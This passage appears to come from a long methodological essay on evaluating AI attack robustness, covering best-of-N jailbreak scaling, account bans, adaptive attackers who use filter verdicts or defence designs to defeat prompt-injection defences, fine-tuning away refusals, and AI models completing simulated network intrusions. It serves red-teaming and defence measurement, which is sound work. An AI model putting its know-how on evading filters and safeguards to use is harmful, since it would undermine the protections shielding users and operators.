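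−log(success rate) = *aN*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave in on 41 percent of requests within 100 tries and 78 percent within 10,000. A power law through those two points gives 62 percent at 1,000 tries and 88 percent at 100,000.

If all 159 requests had been equally hard, a success rate of 41 percent at 100 tries would have risen to 99.5 percent at 1,000. The actual rise was much slower, which is good evidence that requests differ greatly in difficulty. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the final rate. Their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and were too low for the models that ended up with the highest rates.

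Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar law from the differences between requests. They assume that each request has its own fixed *p*, and that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of requests still unbroken then shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α is a fitted constant. With *n* tries already measured, the prediction for *N* is

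1 − (share unbroken after *n* tries) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

If 40 percent of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 20 percent should be unbroken after 1,000 and 10 percent after 10,000.

Across three attack programs, two models and two judges, this method used results from 100 tries to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 points. Estimating *p* separately for each request and putting it into the formula for repeated tries was off by 12 points. That prediction is too low because a request with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimate of zero, so the formula treats it as one that will never succeed.

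Feng and colleagues also found that more tries can reverse the ranking of attack programs. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one program did worse than another on a single try, overtook it by the fifteenth, and led 93 percent to 75 percent at 1,000 tries. A company that ranked the two by single-try results would have prepared for the one that is less successful over many tries.

Biroli disputes that the exponent α is constant. In his experiments on small open-weight models, it rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. At an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many tries reduce the unbroken share by a fifth, while at 2 they reduce it a hundredfold, so a law fitted to the early tries overestimates the model's robustness. Biroli's method lets the exponent change. When fitted to 100 tries and checked against up to 10,000, its estimates of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2,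 compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method on the same two models. On one of those models, the two methods did equally well up to about 300 tries.

He also points out that after enough tries, only the hardest request on the list is left, so the rest of the curve describes that one request. Other researchers had interpreted the sudden bend in the curve as a change in how models fail. But the bend comes later with a longer list, as expected if the list causes it.

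### Many different requests

A company with millions of users also has to worry about rare failures across many different queries, each sent once. If 100,000 different queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will, and a test of a few hundred queries would almost certainly find no failures.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. They estimated the probability *p* that each test query would get a harmful output, even when it was tiny, and took the ten highest. When they plotted −log(−log *p*) for those ten against the logarithm of how rare such a query was, the points fell close to a straight line. Extending the line predicts *p* for the worst query in a much larger set.

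Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the success rate of the worst query among 90,000, and for misuse they came within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time. This is impressive for events that never occurred in the test, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. If the forecast for the worst query is 1 percent, the true rate could be 0.1 or 10 percent. Somebody who sent that query 100 times would have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the first case, and would almost certainly succeed in the second. The forecasts also require that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt.

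### When tries are not independent

When a person learns from failures, their chance of success, *p*, changes from try to try. The chance of at least one success is then 1 minus the product of the chances of failure on each try, and the early tries alone are not enough to calculate it.

An attacker whose chance of success is 0.1 percent on the first try and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each failure will succeed within ten tries 5 percent of the time. An evaluator who assumed a constant chance *p* per try would extrapolate this to 42 percent within 100 tries, but the right answer is 99.5 percent. None of the extrapolation methods covers an attacker like this, and Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that build on earlier failures. This gap is worrying because skilled attackers do build on their failures.

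Dependence can also make the test attacker weaker than the count suggests. A tester who has five ideas and tries each of them 20 times has had something closer to five tries than 100. Zhang and colleagues caught an extreme case in their own work. One of their attacks sent the same text every time to a model whose settings removed nearly all randomness, so their 100 tries were really one try repeated. Each stored reply looked perfectly normal. They fixed the settings, ran everything again, and now recommend counting how many of the replies to each request are distinct. (A low count can be innocent, since a filter that blocks everything returns the same refusal each time.)

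For human testers, it is better to measure the curve directly than to derive it from a formula. Each tester starts afresh on the same goal, and the evaluator records the try on which they succeeded or stopped. Suppose ten testers start, and two succeed by the fortieth try. Four more then run out of time, and two of the remaining four succeed by the hundredth try. A simple count gives 4 successes out of 10, or 40 percent, but it treats the four who ran out of time as if they had failed another 60 tries. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a trial, and they handle it by multiplying the survival rates for each stage. Here 80 percent of testers had not succeeded after 40 tries, and half of those who continued had not succeeded after 100, so the estimated success rate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. The estimate is fair if the testers who stopped were no better or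 worse than those who continued, which is doubtful if they stopped because they were discouraged.

### Putting bans back in

Testers whom nobody bans can make *k* as large as they like. A real attacker's *k* depends on how soon the company closes the account. Let each try succeed with probability *p*, and let each failure lead to a ban with probability *b*. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails, escapes the ban, and is back at the start. The chance *P* that the account ever succeeds is therefore *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*P*, and solving for *P* gives

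*P* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)).

If each try has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure has a 5 percent chance of leading to a ban, an attacker with one account succeeds about 17 percent of the time. A tester who can't be banned would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and would almost always succeed at least once in 1,000.

Accounts are often cheap, though. If each account fails 83 percent of the time, an attacker who uses ten in turn has a 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. At the $5 per account in the invented scam test, fraudsters would need six accounts on average, or $30 per success. So the unlimited test exaggerates what one careless customer can do but is roughly right about a determined group.

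In this model, better detection reduces the attacker's success about as much as better refusals do. Either halving *p* to 0.5 percent or doubling *b* to 10 percent lowers the success rate of one account to 9 percent. An evaluator who tests only with unlimited attempts would miss the benefit of better detection. Linking accounts can help more than either change. If the first ban lets the company close all ten accounts, the crew's chance of success falls back to 17 percent.

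Bans also change which defence looks better in the results of Zhang and colleagues, where the self-check and the classifier were almost level with unlimited tries. If the ban rate is again 5 percent and the broken requests within each group are equally hard, an attacker with one account per request would break about 3 of the 100 requests against the self-check, where most successes took dozens of tries. The attacker would still break about 9 against the classifier, because those requests worked nearly every other time.

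In practice, *b* is unlikely to be constant. The twentieth odd request in an hour looks less like an accident than the first, so later attempts are riskier for the attacker and long runs are rarer than the formula predicts. The company can measure this without interrupting the test by running its usual detection, recording when it would have closed the account, and letting the testers continue. It can then calculate the success rate with and without bans from the same logs. This works well for an automated attack, but human testers who knew they could lose their accounts would probably be more cautious and might take longer to get caught.

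### Attempts in system cards and competitions

Some AI companies now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt injection success rates by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

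One success rate isn't enough, because the scenarios differ in how vulnerable they are. If they had all been equally vulnerable, with a single-attempt rate of 17.8 percent, the attacker would have succeeded in practically all of them by the 25th attempt, but about a fifth had not been broken by the 200th. Those scenarios may still be vulnerable. If the attempts are independent, 200 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5 percent per attempt (at 95 percent confidence), and at that rate another 200 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

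Summaries of system cards tend not to distinguish the success rate per attempt from the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's guide to the June card for Claude Fable 5, highlights a success rate of 0.41 percent for attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and adds that there were 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41 percent is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is extremely robust. If it is the rate per attempt and the scenarios are equally hard, at least one attempt would succeed in 56 percent of them. The headline should have specified "per attempt" or "per scenario".

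A comparison between models has the same weakness if it omits the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says in its executive summary that the model did about as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation reported. Rankings can reverse as attempts increase, so a claim that one model is better needs to include the number of attempts at which it holds. The card also says that Anthropic ran its agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so customers may be better protected than the results suggest.

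Public competitions produce far more attempts than any company's red team. In a 2025 competition held by Gray Swan, participants sent 1.8 million prompt injections to 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. That is about one in 30, but this average isn't the *p* of any particular attacker. The busiest participants count most, people copy whatever has worked, and some keep repeating a successful attack for points while others give up early. The organisers later replayed a selection of the strongest attacks against 19 models, and nearly all of the models broke their rules for most of the goals within 10 to 100 queries. This result is much more useful because it gives a number of tries, but it applies to an attacker who starts with a crowd's best ideas, which few real attackers have until someone publishes them.

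Competition results are also complicated because contestants choose where to spend their effort. In *IH-Challenge* they made more attempts per task against the hardened models, so two models that attract the same number of contestants may have faced very different numbers of attempts. A benchmark can fix the number of attempts in advance. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection. Readers can fairly compare that result with other models' scores if all the models faced the same attacks the same number of times.

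### Reporting a curve

The evaluator should report the success rate as a curve over the number of attempts, with at least the values at 1, 10 and 100 and at the largest number tested. This costs nothing extra if the logs contain every try. Suppose an evaluator has made *M* independent tries at a request and *s* of them succeeded. The chance that *N* tries picked at random from the log include at least one success is

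1 − C(*M* − *s*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*),

where C(*M*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* things from *M*. For a request with 2 successes in 100 tries, this gives 19 percent at ten tries. Averaging over all the requests gives the point on the curve. Zhang and colleagues use this method, which makes no assumption about how difficulty varies between requests. It can't go beyond *M*, so anything further along the curve is an extrapolation and ought to look like one, with a dashed line and the name of the method.

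Each of a human tester's attempts builds on the last, so their order isn't random. For human testers, the curve should show the share who had succeeded by each attempt, as in the example with the ten testers.

The evaluator should also report the judge's false-alarm rate, *f*, with the curve, because a rate of 1 percent would produce a convincing curve even for a model that never fails. To show this effect, the evaluator should run the judge on a few thousand replies already known to be harmless and plot the results as a second line. If the two lines are close, the attack may have achieved nothing.

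Someone with a particular attacker in mind can then read the curve at the number of tries that attacker can make. The invented fraud crew gets about 12 tries from one account and can reach 200 by buying more accounts. If the curve is flat from 12 onward, extra accounts barely help the crew, and the company should work on the few requests that succeed nearly every time. If the curve still climbs steeply between 12 and 200, the company will probably get more from linking the accounts and closing them together.

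## Results from attackers with inside knowledge

Attackers who know how a defence works waste fewer attempts on it, so evaluators often give testers information the company keeps from everyone else. This can be a description of the defence's design, the policy text that states what to block, or the weights, which let testers calculate how changing their input would change the output. Testers are also commonly given oracle access, which lets them submit inputs to a filter or grader and see its verdicts.

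Outsiders can get some kinds of inside knowledge more easily than others. Designs often appear in published papers and safety reports, but someone would have to leak the policy text or steal the weights of a closed model. An oracle is more like a service than a document, so a company can withdraw it. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, is unusually clear about what its test attacker gets: a written description of the defence, a summary of what it blocked, and 200 tries at each task, but nothing from inside the model.

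### Why cryptographers assume the enemy knows the system

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Kerckhoffs's principle, as cryptographers now state it, is that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. This matters because an army can change a key overnight, but it may need years to replace a cipher machine that thousands of people use, and the enemy will probably capture one before then.

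Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle to justify giving their attackers knowledge of the defence and plenty of computing power. They wanted to find out whether each defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors could break in a day isn't secure in the way a good cipher is.

Cryptographers also test ciphers against attackers who can have any message decrypted except the one they want to read. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher, of Bell Labs, showed that web servers were unintentionally giving attackers something close to this ability. Many engineers had thought the test artificial, since no sensible server would decrypt messages for a stranger. A server that received an encrypted message would decrypt it, check its format, and send back an error if the format was wrong. Someone who had recorded another person's encrypted session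 key could send the server altered versions of it and note which ones caused an error. About a million of these yes-or-no replies were enough to recover the key. In 2017 another team found the same weakness on major websites, including Facebook and PayPal.

AI products can leak verdicts in much the same way. If users see a stock message when a chatbot's filter blocks them and a freshly worded reply when the model refuses, they can tell which of the two stopped them. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against copying a model by training another on its answers, suggests that attackers could identify the defence in use by comparing replies to repeated queries.

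Seeing only the defender's verdicts may still help an attacker. In an experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an AI model sorted security alerts and closed those it judged harmless. Without interference, it wrongly closed 19 of 46 attacks. An attacker who saw only the verdicts got 6 of the other 27 closed on the first try and 15 within eight tries. This increase doesn't measure how much the verdicts helped, because an attacker who couldn't see them would also have succeeded more often with eight tries than with one. Against a stronger model, Gemini 4, the attacker succeeded in 4 of 24 cases on the first try, and three more tries produced no further successes.

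### Twelve defences and attackers adapted to them

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences in the best-known experiment with informed attackers in AI. Three of the defences added instructions to the prompt, three trained the model on known attacks, four put a separate filter around the model, and two used a test that attackers supposedly didn't know about. The researchers picked the attack methods they expected to work best against each defence. The methods were a program that learned by trial and error, a search program in which an AI model kept rewriting its best attempts, a calculation from the model's weights, and human contestants.

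The attacks took considerable but not enormous effort. The search program could make up to 800 queries per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The learning program had 32 sessions of five rounds for each case. More than 500 people entered the human competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes.

The search program's results against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, can be compared fairly because the model and the 80 scenarios stayed the same. The exception was the Protect AI filter, for which the researchers left out attack goals that the filter made impossible. In each scenario, an AI agent came across hostile instructions while working on a user's task.

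| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% |
| MELON (hidden test) | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% |

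The fixed attack failed 70 percent of the time even against the undefended model, so a low attack success rate against a defended model was weak evidence that the defense worked. PIGuard held up best, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 percent to 39 percent.

Inside knowledge was not the only difference between the attacks in the two columns. The adapted attack also had many more tries and could learn from them, and against the filters it could query their scores. Nasr and colleagues isolated the effect of knowing the design in only one case, MELON protecting Meta's Llama 3.3. The fixed attack succeeded 23 percent of the time, while the search program succeeded 76 percent of the time without being told about MELON and 95 percent once it had the paper and the code. Of the 72 points gained, 53 came without any knowledge of the defence.

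The human contestants' results point the same way. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, yet at least one of them succeeded in every scenario. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69 percent. So keeping these designs secret would have protected them very little. (The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, though, which few real attackers can do.)

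### Re-tests in 2026

Zhan and colleagues got similar results before Nasr and colleagues did. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues re-tested eight defences in 2025 and bypassed each one more than half the time. The more interesting question for later work was whether any kind of defence survives an attacker who knows about it.

Defences that apply a fixed rule outside the model look the most promising. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups in which a model held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter written in ordinary code checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This comes close to what Kerckhoffs wanted, because knowing a fixed rule doesn't let an attacker talk the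 system out of applying it.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which limits what an agent may do regardless of the model's output. A fixed attack succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. An attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time.

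That last figure can't be right for an informed attacker, who could have ignored the information and used the fixed attack. Taking the better of the two attacks in each of the three applications tested gives 4.8 percent. This is still low, but it reflects only the two attacks tried. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that a weak attack may explain their result as well as a strong defence does. The target was a small model, and Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 45 to 27 percent. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle.

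*RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, is even more careful. Its threat model covers only attackers who choose their text without reference to the defended model, on the grounds that an adaptive attacker has an extra capability and testing against one answers a different question. The researchers tried an adaptive attack program anyway. In most set-ups it never achieved even a partial success, so it had no feedback to improve on, and they declined to report its failures as evidence of robustness. If an attacker has made no use of its inside information, its failures should be read as those of an ordinary attacker.

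### The case for realistic attackers

Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) that researchers spend too much effort on attackers who don't exist. They distinguish a model from a system, which also includes the monitoring, staff and users around the model. A system's operator can ban people, notice harm that builds up over a long conversation, and patch a jailbreak soon after it appears. An attacker who queries a closed model without limit and doesn't hide what they want is therefore unrealistic.

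Some test attackers are unrealistically weak. Anyone who has a model's weights can usually fine-tune it (train it a little further), and a few rounds are generally enough to break its safeguards. So a test that gives the attacker the weights but forbids fine-tuning doesn't represent an outsider, who has no weights, or someone who stole them, who would have no reason to obey the rule.

Companies rely on the measures Wang and colleagues describe. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI treats accounts it considers risky more conservatively, so a tester with a trusted account may see a more permissive system than a suspected criminal would. Secrecy also helps somewhat. The search program failed 24 percent of the time when it didn't know about MELON, compared with 5 percent when it did.

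Wang and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring and patching are good enough only where harm accumulates over many requests or no single answer is catastrophic. If one answer could help someone make a biological weapon, banning the account the next day is too late. They also concede that tests with access to the weights can help developers strengthen a model that outsiders will reach only through the company's servers.

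Another objection to testing with informed attackers is that if they break every defence, the results don't help anyone choose one. Kerckhoffs's principle is a useful standard in cryptography because some ciphers meet it. No defence that depends on a language model's judgement seems to meet it yet, and a company that has to launch a product next month needs to know which imperfect defence is hardest for attackers to break.

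I think both sides are right about different decisions. Somebody who publishes a defence for others to adopt should assume that attackers will read the paper, so a test against an informed attacker is the realistic one. A company deciding whether its own product is ready also needs to know how much protection its secrets and monitoring add, which it can learn only by testing with and without them.

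### What government testers received

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two tests by government institutes with privileged access. From May to August 2025, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, the internal policy on biological misuse, and the AI monitors' reasoning. OpenAI also turned off account bans and, for some tests, individual safeguards. The tests led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

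OpenAI lists the testers' access close to the results and says that real attackers would not have it, which is better than giving only a count of jailbreaks. But it doesn't say which finding depended on which privilege. Some of the flaws were configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, and an outsider might have found those by chance. Others may have depended entirely on reading the monitors' reasoning. OpenAI judges that certain failures would be "much more difficult" for malicious users to find, but it reports no test without the privileges.

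The moderation flags are the most informative detail. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal attack and set off many flags in the process. The flags kept accumulating though nobody acted on them, so they show roughly what would have happened with bans in force. An outsider with less information would presumably have set off more. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch anyone developing such an attack. That seems reasonable for someone working from a single account, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of flags, and the argument doesn't cover people who copy an attack someone else has finished.

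The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system was built. It later attacked the released product. Its attack combined two software flaws with a hijacking of the AI agent, and about half the time it could take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The finished attack worked on the product customers had, so the early access may only have saved CAISI time. An affordance record should therefore state whether the finished attack still needed each privilege.

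Companies have a reason to emphasise their testers' privileges whatever the result, because the privileges make a failed attack more reassuring and a successful one look more excusable. In its safety report for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could say that private firms had found no serious jailbreak even with feedback on what had blocked them. This fairly counts in OpenAI's favour, but how much depends on how much the feedback helped.

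### Withdrawing one advantage at a time

That is straightforward to measure if the attack is automated. Suppose the company with the scam problem tests its chatbot's filter with an attack program that has 100 goals and three kinds of inside knowledge. It then runs the program again from scratch without some of that knowledge, keeping the goals, the judge and the number of attempts the same. The figures are invented.

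| Inside knowledge withdrawn | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Design | 88% |
| Policy text | 86% |
| Design and policy text | 60% |
| Oracle access to the filter | 15% |
| All three | 4% |

Without the oracle, the success rate falls from 90 to 15 percent. With 100 goals, the 95 percent confidence interval for the lower rate runs from about 9 to 23 percent, so this drop can't be due to chance, though the drops of two and four points easily could be.

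The fourth row of figures shows that withdrawing only one item at a time can mislead. The design and the policy text contain much of the same information, so the program does well with either one but loses 30 points when both are withdrawn. A company that withdrew each item only on its own would conclude that neither document needed protecting, so it should also withdraw similar items together.

The attacker has to start afresh without the oracle to show what an outsider can discover. If the company had replayed the 90 successful attacks without the oracle, most would have worked again, because the program needed the verdicts to find the attacks, not to use them. A replay shows what happens once somebody publishes the attacks. Human testers can't forget what they have learned, so each condition needs a new team of similar skill. The new attackers should also be free to look for substitutes,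 such as a home-made copy of the filter that they can query as often as they like.

Inside knowledge sometimes makes no visible difference. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its defence held in 87 percent of cases against an attacker who had full knowledge and a replica of the system, and in 87 percent against one who saw only the output. But the uncertainty range for both figures was 70 to 95 percent, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

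The best real example of taking inside knowledge away from attackers comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), teams of AI agents attacked several models in 100 scenarios. When the attackers could not see the target's reasoning, their success rate within 150 queries fell from 39 to 27 percent against Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 8 percent to zero against Gemini 4 Argon. Against two older models it fell by only two points, which could be chance. The targets ran without Google's external defences, so the figures apply to the models and not to the finished products.

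The attackers that had zero percent success against Argon with its reasoning hidden ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash. A more capable attacker more than made up for the missing information. When Kurakin and colleagues used Argon itself as the attacker, with the reasoning still hidden, success rose from zero to 13 percent against Argon and from 27 to 66 percent against 3.8 Flash.

Another comparison shows the same thing more directly. Some attackers began with a collection of strategies that had worked before. Removing this collection cut the weaker attacker's success rate against 3.8 Flash from 27 to 9 percent, but the stronger attacker's only from 66 to 65 percent. How much an affordance helps depends on the attacker, so testing with a weak attacker can make secrecy look far more protective than it would be against a strong one.

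### How long the lower figure lasts

The company could report from this hypothetical test that an attack program of this strength, with this many attempts, achieved 15 percent of its goals when it couldn't see the filter's verdicts. This result is a good reason to give every refused user the same message and to restrict which employees can query the filter. It doesn't predict how many scams will succeed, and it holds only while the verdicts stay secret.

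Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that attackers obtain the verdicts or build a good substitute. The secret then has a 54 percent chance of lasting a year, and the expected success rate at the end of that year is

0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 90,

or about 50 percent. If the monthly chance is 1 percent, the expected rate is about 24 percent. Hardly anyone knows their own leak rate, so it is more honest to report both measured figures, with 15 percent as the result while the secret holds and 90 percent as the result after a leak.

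Kerckhoffs allowed one secret, the key, because an army can replace it. Some secrets of an AI defence are harder to replace. If its filter leaks, the company can retrain it so that old copies become less useful to attackers. It can't do much about a leaked policy text, since any new version has to forbid the same scams. The company may not notice a leak until successful scams increase, so it should repeat the test on a schedule and whenever the filter or the wording of refusals changes. Even while the oracle is still secret, a tester who had access to it could post a working attack online, and anyone could use it the same day.

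## Testing what a model can be made to do

A company has reason to protect its filter's secrets only if the model behind the filter can do something harmful. To find out whether it can, evaluators have the model act as the attacker, or as an attacker's assistant, and give it as much help as possible. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, run out of time, or been hindered by badly built tools, and a real attacker might be able to fix any of those problems.

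### How evaluators help a model

The most basic help for a tester is a version of the model that doesn't refuse, often called "helpful-only". Developers can make one by training the model a little further and rewarding it for answering harmful requests. For an open-weight model, this gives the tester no advantage over real attackers, since people have published "uncensored" versions of many such models. For a closed model, it stands in for a jailbreak that works every time, which few attackers have.

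Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on problems from the dangerous field, so that it becomes more skilled at the harmful task as well as more willing to do it. This makes it harder to tell whether the training brought out an ability or taught it, but the difference hardly matters if attackers have the weights and can afford the same training.

A scaffold can turn a model that answers questions into one that works on a task for hours. Real attackers build scaffolds too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, describes intruders who built one around a commercial coding agent and got past the model's refusals by passing their work off as defensive testing.

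A model's token budget, the number of word fragments it may read and write during a task, limits how long it can work. Attackers can match even a large budget if the target is worth the money.

Hints give the model something it would otherwise have to discover, much like the leg-ups given to people testing a bank's security. If a model succeeds only with a hint, someone who could supply the missing step might get the rest of the attack from the model.

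Evaluators also often leave the target undefended, so the model doesn't have to avoid detection. A real attacker can't buy this advantage, but can look for victims who have no security staff.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers of open-weight models used to estimate possible harm mainly by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are nearly useless for this once attackers have the weights and can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI instead trained a version of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

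OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, data on harmful tasks and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the company's methods for training its own reasoning models. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it on expert questions while it browsed the web. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the hacker must find a hidden piece of text.

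The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The biology comparison used a version of o3 that didn't refuse.

The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it always refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its knowledge. After the training, it beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

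The hacking training barely helped. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not improve it by removing refusals. The trained version made no attempt to use its browser 74 percent of the time. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or misunderstanding a tool's time limit. The researchers also tried training the model on another model's successful attempts and having it choose among several next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points.

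By one estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. Someone searching public source code for flaws can make that many tries in private. On a live network, an intruder with a 1 percent chance of being noticed on each try would have only a 2.5 percent chance of making 367 tries unnoticed.

OpenAI released the model partly because of these results. The study was a big improvement on counting refusals, but "worst case" is too strong a description. OpenAI's training methods were probably better than most attackers', but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data were limited and their scaffolds basic. They also didn't try restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. An attacker who did better on any of these might get more out of gpt-oss, and OpenAI can't recall the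 weights. (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang gave feedback on the work. The acknowledgements thank them but don't give their criticisms.)

The comparison with the other open-weight models was also uneven, because only gpt-oss received the extra training. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it is, which is the safer error for someone deciding whether to release it. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the other models could become with the same training.

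Even a fair comparison with existing models can mislead when companies use it repeatedly. If ten successive releases each add three points to a biology score, each looks like a small advance, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

The hacking result was soon out of date. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could finish any of the five simulated networks without hints. A year later, *Sovereign by necessity?* judged that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network without human help was no longer confined to a few closed models.

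### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones, in which the attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model had a budget of 100 million tokens, finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The seven unsuccessful attempts must therefore have stopped after about 18 steps on average.

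An average of 22 steps sounds like two-thirds of the attack, but the later steps take longer. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on earlier models, the best run also reached 22 steps. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert 6 hours, out of 14 for the whole range. (It later put the whole range at 20 hours, so these estimates are rough.)

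Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model can complete the attack under these conditions, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

Small differences in reliability at each step have a large effect on how often a model finishes a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that got each one right 90 percent of the time would finish in 3 percent of its attempts. At 96 percent per step it would finish in 27 percent, and at 99 percent in 72 percent. A modest improvement in the scaffold could therefore turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does.

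AISI cautioned that nobody was defending the range, and some evidence suggests that this matters a lot. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted in March 2026 that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on ranges with some defences. The systems sometimes got past them, but were unreliable over a whole attack and left warning signals.

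Nobody has measured how many of Mythos Preview's three successes a security team would have stopped. An evaluator could estimate this the same way as the effect of bans, by recording every alarm and letting the attack continue. The log would show how far the model had got when the first serious alarm went off, and a security team could say how quickly it would normally respond.

### The newest models and a harder network

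The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak route that AISI had planted for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its own, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

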